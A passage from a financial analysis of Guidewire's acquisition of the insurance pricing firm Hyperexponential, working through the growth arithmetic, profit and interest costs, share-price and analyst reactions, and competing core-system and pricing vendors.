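- Market value covers only the shares. A buyer of Guidewire would also take on its debts and get its cash, while the price of Hyperexponential already adjusts for both.
- Guidewire's shareholders also own a services business, which had revenue of $270 million in fiscal 2026 that ARR leaves out.
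- A share price is the price of a small stake. Someone who buys a whole company and can then run it usually has to pay more.

The biggest difference is growth. A company whose revenue will double in two years is worth more today than one of the same size whose revenue will double in five. For the base price to equal ten times ARR, Hyperexponential would need ARR of $170 million, slightly more than twice the July 2027 figure. It would reach that about two years later at 45% annual growth, just under three years later at 30%, and five years later at 16%. Investors may well pay less than ten times ARR by then, because Hyperexponential will presumably be growing more slowly.

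### What 150 basis points of organic growth require

Guidewire expects Hyperexponential to add at least 1.5 percentage points to organic ARR growth from fiscal 2028. A short formula shows how little a fast-growing business adds to the growth rate of a much larger one.

Let w be Hyperexponential's share of the combined ARR at the start of the year, h its growth rate, and g the growth rate of Guidewire's existing business. The combined company grows by:

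w × h + (1 − w) × g

Without Hyperexponential, it would have grown by g. Subtracting g leaves the contribution of the purchase:

w × (h − g)

If Hyperexponential grew only as fast as Guidewire, it would add nothing to the growth rate, however well it was doing as a business.

Guidewire's guidance of December 3 gives a rough value for g. 24/7 Wall St. reported a full-year forecast of $1.70 billion to $1.72 billion, excluding Hyperexponential, but didn't name the measure. It must be revenue, since ARR would have to rise by more than a third to reach that range. The middle of the range is 16% above fiscal 2026 revenue. ARR has been growing faster. It rose about 18.5% in twelve months, from the $1.063 billion Guidewire reported for the same quarter a year earlier.

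Two reports give reasons to prefer the lower number. Insider Monkey's *Guidewire (GWRE) Grew Fiscal 2026 ARR 19%* pointed to slower near-term growth, and IT-Times' *Versicherungs-Software im Fokus* (2026) reported that Guidewire had dampened expectations for the quarter to January. However, falling license revenue holds back total revenue more than it does ARR.

If Guidewire's existing ARR grows by 16%, it would be $1,435 million in July 2027. Adding $80 million from Hyperexponential gives $1,515 million, so Hyperexponential's share of the total (w) is 5.3%. To add 1.5 points to the combined growth rate, Hyperexponential has to grow 28 points faster than Guidewire (1.5 ÷ 0.053), or by about 44%. If Guidewire grows by 18.5%, Hyperexponential has to grow by 47%.

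Guidewire said the contribution would start in fiscal 2028 but gave no end date. The table shows what would happen if Hyperexponential added exactly 1.5 points every year while Guidewire's existing business kept growing by 16%. The ARR figures are in millions of dollars.

| July | Guidewire's existing business | Hyperexponential | Combined | Hyperexponential's growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1,435 | 80 | 1,515 | |
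| 2028 | 1,665 | 116 | 1,781 | 44% |
| 2029 | 1,931 | 161 | 2,092 | 39% |
| 2030 | 2,240 | 218 | 2,458 | 35% |

The required rate falls because Hyperexponential becomes a larger part of the whole. By July 2030, even the full price of $2.1 billion would be slightly less than ten times its ARR. The forecasts are therefore reasonably consistent with the price, provided Hyperexponential keeps up this growth for three years after the first.

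Hyperexponential needs about $36 million of new ARR in fiscal 2028. If it would have grown by 35% as an independent company, it would have added $28 million, and sales through Guidewire would have to supply the other $8 million, or four insurers at $2 million each. A PolicyCenter contract with one of Hyperexponential's customers would also help, if the customer wouldn't otherwise have bought it. Four large insurers in a year seems achievable for Guidewire, which has more than 570 customers, although insurers are slow to choose pricing software.

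A higher starting point would also make the forecast easier to meet. With $100 million of ARR in July 2027, Hyperexponential would need to grow by 39% the next year instead of 44%.

Guidewire may instead be using a less demanding calculation, dividing Hyperexponential's new ARR by the combined total without subtracting the growth that a business of the same size would have had anyway. In that case, 28% growth would be enough, and the combined company would grow only about 0.65 points faster than Guidewire alone. "Add to organic growth" more naturally has the stricter meaning, but neither EconoTimes nor secwatch.observer gives the method.

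Guidewire's recent forecasts have been cautious. In December 2025, it expected to end fiscal 2026 with ARR between $1,220 million and $1,230 million. It raised the range to $1,229–1,237 million in June and finished at $1,242 million. Given that record, management may well expect to beat "at least 650" and "at least 150" too. But ARR is much easier to forecast when most of it comes from long contracts with existing customers, including price increases they have already accepted. Most of Hyperexponential's growth in fiscal 2028 has to come from contracts that insurers haven't signed yet.

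### The effect on profit

Hyperexponential will reduce Guidewire's profits at first. 24/7 Wall St. put the reduction at roughly $15 million of non-GAAP operating income, a measure that excludes costs such as employees' stock awards and the amortization of purchased software. It didn't give the period, but the rest of fiscal 2027 seems most likely.

A $15 million drag would reduce Guidewire's adjusted profit by about 4%, based on a fiscal 2026 total of about $339 million. Guidewire's June outlook implied about $228 million for the first three quarters, and StockStory's *GWRE Q2 Deep Dive* (2026) gives $111.3 million for the fourth.

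The loss is larger relative to Hyperexponential's own revenue. If Guidewire owns the company for seven and a half months of the fiscal year and ARR averages $70 million, revenue would be about $44 million. A $15 million loss would then mean that Hyperexponential was spending about $1.34 for every dollar of revenue. Some of that spending may be the one-time cost of combining the two companies. Many young software companies lose money at this rate while they grow, so the figure isn't alarming, but Hyperexponential can't help repay the loan soon.

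Operating income also leaves out interest, which will probably cost Guidewire more than Hyperexponential's losses. At an assumed 6% interest rate, the loan would cost $60 million a year. The $700 million of cash might otherwise have earned 4%, or $28 million a year. The interest and lost earnings total $88 million a year, or $66 million after tax at 25%. Guidewire's net profit over the past year was about $140 million, based on the revenue and margin in 24/7 Wall St.'s company profile. On these assumptions, financing the purchase would take almost half of that profit.

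Reported profit will fall further because accounting rules require Guidewire to assign part of the price to assets such as Hyperexponential's software and customer contracts, then write them off over their useful lives. If it assigned $700 million and wrote this off over ten years, the yearly charge would be $70 million. The charge uses no cash, and investors often ignore it. They have more reason to count the interest, which Guidewire has to pay in cash every year. Adjusted operating income leaves out both the charge and the interest, so an investor who follows only that figure will see a $15 million reduction and miss most of the cost.

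### When the purchase would pay for itself

Suppose Guidewire wants a 10% yearly return on the base price, or $170 million before tax. Its own adjusted operating margin was about 23% in fiscal 2026 and 27% in the last quarter, so 30% is a fairly generous guess for a mature Hyperexponential. At that margin, Hyperexponential would need revenue of about $570 million a year, seven times the ARR that Guidewire's forecast implies for July 2027. Reaching that would take six and a half years at 35% annual growth, or almost nine at 25%. The yearly profit needed is actually higher than $170 million, because Guidewire has to wait for the profit and pay for the losses in the meantime.

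Growing sevenfold would be hard with pricing software alone. At the present rate of about 0.11% of premium, Hyperexponential's customers would have to run more than $500 billion of commercial premium through the software. Hyperexponential could instead charge more for each dollar of premium, but insurers would probably accept this only if the software did work they now pay people to do. The AI agents therefore matter a great deal to the purchase price. If hyperoperator, the agent that prepares a submission for a decision, lets an insurer handle many more cases with the same underwriters, Hyperexponential can ask for a share of the saving. If general AI models make reading submissions cheap for everyone, the company will have to rely on its pricing engine, which is valuable but has a smaller market.

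Some of the return could appear elsewhere in Guidewire. If owning Hyperexponential made the existing business grow half a percentage point faster, it would add about $7 million of ARR in fiscal 2028. The purchase may also stop a competitor from supplying the software underwriters work in. That could be worth a lot, but no one will be able to measure it, so a company can use this argument to justify almost any price.

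The purchase could disappoint even if Hyperexponential kept growing. If it grew by 16% a year after July 2027, in line with Guidewire, it would have ARR of about $125 million in July 2030. At ten times ARR, it would be worth $1.25 billion, which is $450 million less than the base price. Guidewire would probably not have to pay the earnout, but slow growth wouldn't entitle it to recover any of the $1.7 billion. Growth could slow, for example, if experienced engineers left or if insurers that use another company's core system chose a more neutral supplier. With perhaps 40 customers paying $2 million each, Hyperexponential would lose a tenth of its ARR if four left in one year.

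Outsiders may find it difficult to tell whether Hyperexponential is growing as Guidewire expects. Guidewire should easily reach the 6.5 points in fiscal 2027 if the deal closes on time, so fiscal 2028 is the first real test, and Guidewire doesn't normally publish ARR by product. The earnout may provide a clue, because under US accounting rules a buyer generally has to estimate what it will owe, update the estimate as the business develops, and count any increase as an expense. Such an expense would reduce Guidewire's reported profit, but it would probably mean that Hyperexponential was growing faster than Guidewire assumed at closing.

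## How investors, analysts and competitors responded

Guidewire's shares fell about 8% on December 4, the day after its quarterly results. The purchase probably contributed only a little to the fall, because its terms had been public for more than five weeks and the results gave investors other reasons to sell. Several stock analysts lowered their price targets that day but kept their ratings. Competitors already sell products similar to those of each part of the combined company. Some can also offer insurers underwriting software from a company that doesn't sell core systems, which Hyperexponential soon won't be able to do.

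### The share price before and after the announcement

Guidewire's share price swung widely in 2026 before the company announced the deal. The shares opened at $162.48 on September 4 (Griffin, 2026, *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) Price Target Raised to $210.00*). They lost 20.6% that day after Guidewire gave a disappointing revenue forecast (StockStory, 2026, *Why Guidewire Software (GWRE) Shares Are Falling Today*). On September 28, chief executive Mike Rosenbaum sold shares at an average of $142.65 (Hupp, 2026, *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) CEO Sells $171,180.00 in Stock*). A week later he sold more at $152.52, a 7% higher price (Rich, 2026, *Guidewire Software (NYSE:GWRE) Stock*).

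| Date in 2026 | Share price | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| June 16 | $118.74 | Four months before the deal |
| September 4 | $162.48 | Opening price, the day after the annual results |
| September 28 | $142.65 | Four weeks before the deal |
| October 5 | $152.52 | Three weeks before the deal |
| December 3 | $150.26 | Close, minutes before the quarterly results |
| December 4 | about $139 | First trading day after the results |

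The last price comes from *Guidewire Drops 8% on the Day Analysts Cut Targets* (Hillerberg, 2026), an article that the market data company ORTEX generated automatically and Hillerberg edited. It lists December 10 as the date of results that Guidewire had already published, and it describes the previous results as a miss when they beat expectations. Its prices and analysts' targets are probably more reliable than its explanations.

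Guidewire's shares fell only 1.5% between October 5 and December 3, but they didn't stay near $150. According to Hillerberg, Rosenbaum sold 1,200 shares every week from late October, at prices between $136 and $188. If that range is right, the shares rose to 23% above their October 5 price and then lost the whole gain. Rosenbaum's sales followed a plan set up in advance, so they don't indicate what Rosenbaum thought of the deal.

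Investors may have liked the deal at first and then changed their minds, or the rise and fall may have been unrelated to it. Even the price change on October 27 would be weak evidence of their opinion, because StockStory counted 39 moves of more than 5% in a year, about one every six or seven trading days. If those moves were spread evenly, any three-day period would have a 40% chance of including at least one.

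The whole market was also unsettled. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% on November 5, to about 12% below its October record. The index was slightly lower still after December 4 (Xinhua, 2026, *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*), when Guidewire's shares were about 9% below their October 5 price. The comparison favors Guidewire because the index's fall is measured from its peak, but it gives no sign that investors treated Guidewire much worse than other technology companies.

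### Why the shares fell in December

Guidewire's December results beat analysts' expectations. 24/7 Wall St. reported adjusted earnings of $0.90 per share, against the expected $0.72, and revenue of $381 million, against $376 million. Chief financial officer Jeff Cooper said that recurring revenue, total revenue and operating income all exceeded the top of Guidewire's forecasts.

But Guidewire had made those forecasts easier to beat. Before September, analysts expected revenue of $387.6 million for the quarter. Guidewire then forecast about $375 million, and analysts lowered their estimates to match. It reported $381 million, which beat the new estimate but was 1.7% below the old one. An investor who sold in September because growth seemed to be slowing had little reason to buy the shares again in December.

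Cloud growth slowed too. Subscription and support revenue rose 29% from a year earlier, compared with 33% for all of fiscal 2026, while license and services revenue fell. IT-Times linked the results to a weaker outlook for the quarter ending in January.

Guidewire also seems to have left its full-year forecast roughly unchanged. Hillerberg gives a range of $1.707 billion to $1.727 billion, which is probably the September forecast, since the article's other figures are for the year that ended in July. 24/7 Wall St. gives the December forecast as $1.70 billion to $1.72 billion. The difference may just be rounding. Either way, a company that beats its forecast for one quarter without raising its forecast for the year in effect expects a little less from the other three quarters.

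The deal also gave investors reason to worry about the cost of combining the companies and the reduction of roughly $15 million in adjusted operating income. These concerns can explain only part of the fall in Guidewire's market value, which dropped by about $940 million on December 4. If investors assumed that the $15 million reduction would recur every year, which is unlikely, and valued it at 25 times, it would account for $375 million, or 40% of the loss. A one-time reduction of $15 million would hardly affect the price.

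24/7 Wall St. also linked Guidewire's negative free cash flow in the quarter to the costs of the acquisition. That explanation is doubtful because Guidewire hadn't yet paid for Hyperexponential, and it usually uses cash in its first quarter, when it pays annual bonuses.

Other software companies' shares provide a better test. Guidewire's shares lost 7.7% over the week, and the median loss among its closest peers was 7.1%, according to Hillerberg. Guidewire's were almost unchanged for the week until the results came out, so nearly all of the loss came on the last day, December 4. If its peers also fell mainly that day, most of Guidewire's loss was part of a general decline. If they fell earlier in the week, Guidewire's shares had held up well until its own news brought them down. On December 3, before the results, Guidewire's shares fell 1.8% while the Nasdaq 100 rose 1.0%, so at least some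 investors were already nervous.

Investors also had to wait longer for a combined forecast. When Guidewire announced the deal, it said it would update its guidance for the year on the December call, according to secwatch.observer. The December forecast excluded Hyperexponential. Until the purchase closes and Guidewire publishes new figures, shareholders have to estimate the combined revenue, profit and interest themselves or wait.

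### Analysts' ratings and targets

A price target is the share price an analyst expects, usually in about a year. Most analysts reach it by forecasting a company's revenue or profit and multiplying that by what they think investors will pay for each dollar of it. A target can therefore fall because the analyst expects less from the company, or because investors are paying less for software companies in general.

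Analysts strongly favored Guidewire before the deal. In early September, twelve rated the shares a buy and four a hold, with an average target of $216.23, according to Griffin. Many published their views on September 4, while the shares were losing a fifth of their value, and they mostly kept to their earlier views. Ken Wong of Oppenheimer raised his target that day from $200 to $210. Those with hold ratings included Tyler Radke of Citi, whose target was $181, and Mayank Tandon of Needham, according to Google. Goldman Sachs had been more optimistic than most but cut its target from $255 to $225 in June, while keeping its buy rating, according to MarketBeat (2026).

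The table shows the analysts whose targets Hillerberg reported on after the December results. The earlier ratings and targets are from September.

| Analyst | Before the deal | On December 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Rishi Jaluria, RBC | Buy, $215 | Cut to $175 |
| Allan Verkhovski, BTIG | Buy, $220 | Unchanged at $220 |
| Michael Turrin, Wells Fargo | Buy, $195 | Cut |
| J. Parker Lane, Stifel | Buy, $225 | Cut |
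| Billy Fitzsimmons, Piper Sandler | Buy, $210 | Cut |
| Tamjid Chowdhury, Guggenheim | Buy | Cut |

Jefferies also cut its target. It had started covering Guidewire only in November, with a hold rating and a target of $175. It is the only firm here that began coverage after the deal, and its view was less favorable than most. But it began during a sell-off, which would have lowered almost any new target.

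Jaluria's $40 cut was the largest. Guidewire has about 84 million shares, so the $1.7 billion base price is about $20 per share, and the full earnout would add about $5. Even an analyst who thought Hyperexponential was worthless would have reason to cut the target by only $20 to $25. At least $15 of Jaluria's cut must therefore have another cause, such as lower forecasts for Guidewire or lower prices for software shares.

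The average price target also fell mostly after the December results, although analysts had already had five weeks to lower their targets because of the deal. The average was about $216 in September, before the deal was announced, and $211 shortly before the results, according to 24/7 Wall St. A few days after the results, it was $198. These averages come from different data companies, which don't all count the same analysts, so a difference of a few dollars means little.

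The remaining targets are still far above the share price of $139, which would have to rise 26% to reach Jaluria's new target and 58% to reach Verkhovski's. Analysts' targets are usually above the market price, and in September they were 50% above it on average and turned out to be wrong. The targets are better evidence of which way opinion is moving than of what the shares are worth.

### The case investors made for and against

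Supporters of the deal most often cited growth. On the morning of the announcement, 24/7 Wall St. wrote that the deal "resets the growth math investors have been modeling". It does change the growth forecast, since Guidewire expects it to add 6.5 percentage points in fiscal 2027. But Guidewire is buying that growth, so shareholders gain from it only if Hyperexponential is worth more than the purchase price.

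Supporters of the shares otherwise rely mostly on Guidewire's existing business. Hillerberg mentions 62 cloud deals in fiscal 2026 and a decision by one of the ten largest US insurers to use PolicyCenter, Guidewire's policy system. Guidewire could later sell Hyperexponential's software to every new cloud customer. It may have to wait, because an insurer replacing its policy system will seldom want to rebuild its pricing models in the same year, with many of the same people.

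One criticism is that Guidewire's shares were expensive even after they fell, at 24 to 25 times expected 2027 adjusted EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Buying a company that loses money raises this ratio in the short term. Guidewire at least avoided paying with its own shares. At the December 3 price, it would have had to issue about 11 million shares, or 13% of the total, and anyone who agreed with the analysts' targets would have thought it a poor time to issue them.

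Hillerberg puts Guidewire's cash at $1.215 billion and its debt at $678 million, so it had about $540 million more cash than debt. After it pays the base price in cash, it will have roughly $1.2 billion more debt than cash. Some shareholders own companies like Guidewire partly for their low debt, and they have a reasonable complaint even if the software turns out well.

Management answered the worry about cost with its growth forecast, which it presented together with the price in October. That answer is incomplete because the forecast covers recurring revenue but not the interest on the loan. In response to concern about slowing growth, Cooper pointed in December to results that beat Guidewire's own outlook, though that outlook had been low. Rosenbaum cited attendance at the October conference as evidence of momentum in the industry, but attendance is a weak measure of demand because many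 attendees already use Guidewire's software and others work for consultants who install it.

Another concern is that Guidewire depends on a few customers. Its ten largest customers supplied 20% of its revenue and of its ARR in fiscal 2025. Buying Hyperexponential would lower their share of ARR to about 19% if the same ten still supply 20% of Guidewire's ARR in July 2027 and Hyperexponential's $80 million comes entirely from other insurers. Their share could rise instead if some of them buy Hyperexponential's software, as Guidewire wants. Those insurers would then find it harder to leave, but Guidewire would lose more revenue if one did.

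Short sellers, who borrow shares and sell them in the hope of buying them back for less, did not rush to bet against Guidewire. The number of shares sold short fell by 27% over the month, to 3.6% of those available for trading, according to Hillerberg. This may not reflect their view of the deal, because they may have been taking profits after a fall in the share price, and few would base a bet on one acquisition.

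### Rival core systems

Whether Hyperexponential can grow as fast as Guidewire expects depends partly on what else insurers can buy. None of the main competitors has exactly the same mix of products:

| Company | What it sells | Where it competes |
|---|---|---|
| Duck Creek | Policy, billing and claims systems, and a separate rating product | Guidewire's core systems and standard commercial rating |
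| Majesco | Core systems for P&C and life insurers, with underwriting tools | Guidewire's core systems and UnderwritingCenter |
| Sapiens | Core systems in many countries, and underwriting software for specialty insurers | Guidewire's core systems and Hyperexponential's London business |
| Akur8 | Software that fits pricing models to claims data | Mainly PricingCenter |
| Earnix | Pricing and rating for insurers and banks | Mainly PricingCenter |
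| WTW's Radar | Pricing models and live rating, with a newer product for commercial underwriting | PricingCenter and Hyperexponential |
| Federato | A workbench that ranks submissions by how well they fit the insurer's portfolio | UnderwritingCenter and Hyperexponential's triage and agents |

Duck Creek is Guidewire's most direct rival for the business of large American insurers. Its rating product can calculate a premium from the insurer's tables and pass it straight to the policy system, which is enough for a corner shop or a small office. It is less suited to an actuary modelling the food distributor's three warehouses, or an underwriter testing how better wall panels in the cold store would change the price. An insurer that runs Duck Creek and writes complicated commercial risks therefore has good reason to buy a separate pricing tool, and Hyperexponential's is one of the obvious choices.

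Sapiens made a similar purchase in 2025, when it bought AdvantageGo, which makes underwriting software for London's commercial and specialty insurers. That deal was far smaller than Guidewire's, but it means Guidewire won't be the only core-system maker in London with its own underwriting product. Verisk, an American insurance data company, also sells policy and pricing software to London insurers.

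The prices investors have paid for whole core-system companies show how much Guidewire is counting on growth. Vista Equity Partners bought Duck Creek in 2023 for about $2.6 billion, and Advent agreed in 2025 to pay about $2.5 billion for Sapiens. Guidewire could pay $2.1 billion for Hyperexponential, which has much less revenue than either had.

Majesco was also bought by a private equity firm, Thoma Bravo, in 2020. Companies with such owners don't normally hold public earnings calls, so outsiders are more likely to learn their plans from product launches and contract wins. But anything a rival released in the six weeks after October 27 would mostly reflect earlier decisions, because no company could design and build a pricing engine that quickly.

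### Pricing specialists

The customers of Akur8, Earnix and Radar include many car and home insurers, which have far more claims to learn from than a specialty insurer does. Suppose a car insurer has 500,000 policies and 5% of them produce a claim each year. That gives its actuaries 25,000 claims, and chance alone typically moves such a total by only about 0.6%. For the insurer of 1,000 warehouses, which has about 20 serious losses, the figure is 22%.

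Software that searches the data for small differences between drivers is useful when an insurer has 25,000 claims. Akur8 automates much of this work while producing models that actuaries can still read. Earnix also helps an insurer estimate how customers will respond to a price, which matters when thousands of people compare quotes online. When there are only 20 losses, such methods can find very little, so the actuary has to combine the insurer's own claims with outside data and judgment.

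These companies are therefore a more serious threat to PricingCenter than to Hyperexponential's main business. The threat to Hyperexponential is greater where commercial policies are more alike. An insurer of 200,000 small shops has enough claims to use statistical methods and doesn't want an underwriter to look at each shop. If Hyperexponential has to expand beyond specialty insurance to justify the price Guidewire agreed to pay, it will compete with the pricing specialists.

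Akur8 is Hyperexponential's partner, and insurers can use their products together. After the purchase, Hyperexponential would belong to Guidewire, whose PricingCenter competes with Akur8. Both partners still benefit from working together while they share customers, so there is no strong reason to end the partnership. But Akur8 may be more reluctant to tell Hyperexponential about unreleased features.

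Many insurers use Radar to set premiums even though its owner, the broker and consulting company WTW, is hardly neutral. WTW's brokers negotiate with insurers on behalf of clients who want lower premiums, and an insurer would strongly object if those brokers could see its technical prices. Insurers presumably use Radar anyway because they trust the separation between WTW's broking and software businesses and would find the software hard to replace.

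### Underwriting start-ups

Federato, an American start-up, is closer to the newer half of Hyperexponential's business. Its software helps underwriters decide which submissions to work on first, taking into account what the insurer already covers. If an insurer that covers six warehouses on a flood plain is asked to cover a seventh, the software should have much the same effect as Hyperexponential's triage and portfolio tools. Send, a London company, also sells a workbench to specialty insurers.

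These companies depend less on owning the pricing model. A Federato customer can keep its existing rating system, even an old one, and change only how underwriters receive and handle cases. This makes the product easier to buy for an insurer that is content with its prices but slow to answer brokers. The product is also easier for competitors to copy, because general language models have made reading and sorting submissions much cheaper.

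Start-ups can also tell an insurer that runs Duck Creek or Sapiens that they have no core system to sell and no reason to favor one. Hyperexponential can say the same until the purchase closes. But some insurers will feel safer buying from Guidewire than from a young company that might run out of money or be sold, and large insurers often check a supplier's finances before trusting it with important work.

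### Insurers with another company's core system

Suppose a specialty insurer uses Hyperexponential to price the distributor's warehouse and Duck Creek to issue the policy. Its underwriter agrees a premium of $18,000, and a connector sends the premium and terms to Duck Creek. After the purchase, Hyperexponential will belong to Guidewire, Duck Creek's biggest competitor. On the day ownership changes, the insurer's pricing models will still run and its contract will still be in force.

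The problems would come gradually, and could arise without either company meaning to harm the customer. If Duck Creek changed the way its system receives policy data while Hyperexponential's engineers were busy with PolicyCenter, the insurer might wait three months for a working connector and retype premiums in the meantime. New features might work with PolicyCenter first. Duck Creek could also be slower to share its technical plans, since it would be giving them to a competitor.

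Confidential data is a separate worry, because Hyperexponential holds an insurer's pricing models and records of the risks it refused. Guidewire's sales team would benefit even from knowing that the insurer was unhappy with how slowly Duck Creek issued policies. An insurer can limit most of this risk by restricting in its contract who may see its data and for what purpose, but it has to think of this before the renewal.

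Guidewire has a financial reason to treat these customers well. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer using Duck Creek pays Hyperexponential $2 million a year and would pay Guidewire $6 million a year for a core system. If poor service raised the chance of the insurer switching to Guidewire's core system by 2 percentage points, Guidewire would gain an average of $120,000 a year. If it also raised the chance of the insurer dropping Hyperexponential by 10 percentage points, Guidewire would lose an average of $200,000 a year. Insurers change core systems so rarely that using poor service to make them switch would seldom be profitable.

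The earnout strengthens that incentive. Recurring revenue from a Duck Creek customer should count toward Hyperexponential's targets as much as revenue from a PolicyCenter customer, so the sellers have reason to keep both. This added incentive ends with the earnout period, so an insurer signing a five-year contract has more reason to worry about the last years than the first.

The companies' public statements are reassuring but general. At its October conference, Guidewire promised insurers an "open" core platform, which concerns other companies' software connecting to Guidewire's core system. A Duck Creek customer needs a different assurance, that Hyperexponential's software will keep working properly with a core system Guidewire would like to replace. Hyperexponential markets its software as connecting to whatever policy system an insurer has, but that describes the current product and doesn't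 commit a future owner to maintaining every connection.

An insurer could ask for a firmer contract that requires Hyperexponential to update its connector within, say, 60 days of a change to the other system, and to offer new features to all customers at the same time. The contract could also cap price increases at renewal and let the insurer take its models and pricing records if it leaves. Because actuaries write the models in Python, another supplier could reuse some of the code, although the parts that rely on Hyperexponential's own tools would need rewriting. Large insurers have enough bargaining power to get terms like these, but a small one will probably have to accept the standard contract.

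When Guidewire agreed to buy the search software ProNavigator in 2025, 22 of the 34 organizations using it were not Guidewire customers. If most of those 22 renew their contracts over the next few years, Hyperexponential's customers will have less reason to worry about Guidewire's ownership. The comparison is imperfect because pricing models are more sensitive than a search tool, and insurers may accept an owner for their search software that they would reject for their pricing software.

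The cost to Guidewire could be noticeable but not disastrous. If a third of Hyperexponential's $80 million of ARR came from insurers that use a rival's core system, and a quarter of that revenue left in fiscal 2028, the loss would be about $7 million. Hyperexponential would then need about $43 million of new ARR that year, instead of $36 million, to add the 1.5 points of growth that Guidewire forecasts. Losing new business could matter more than losing existing customers, because an insurer that already has 20 models in the software will tolerate a lot before it leaves, while one choosing its first pricing tool can pick another supplier.
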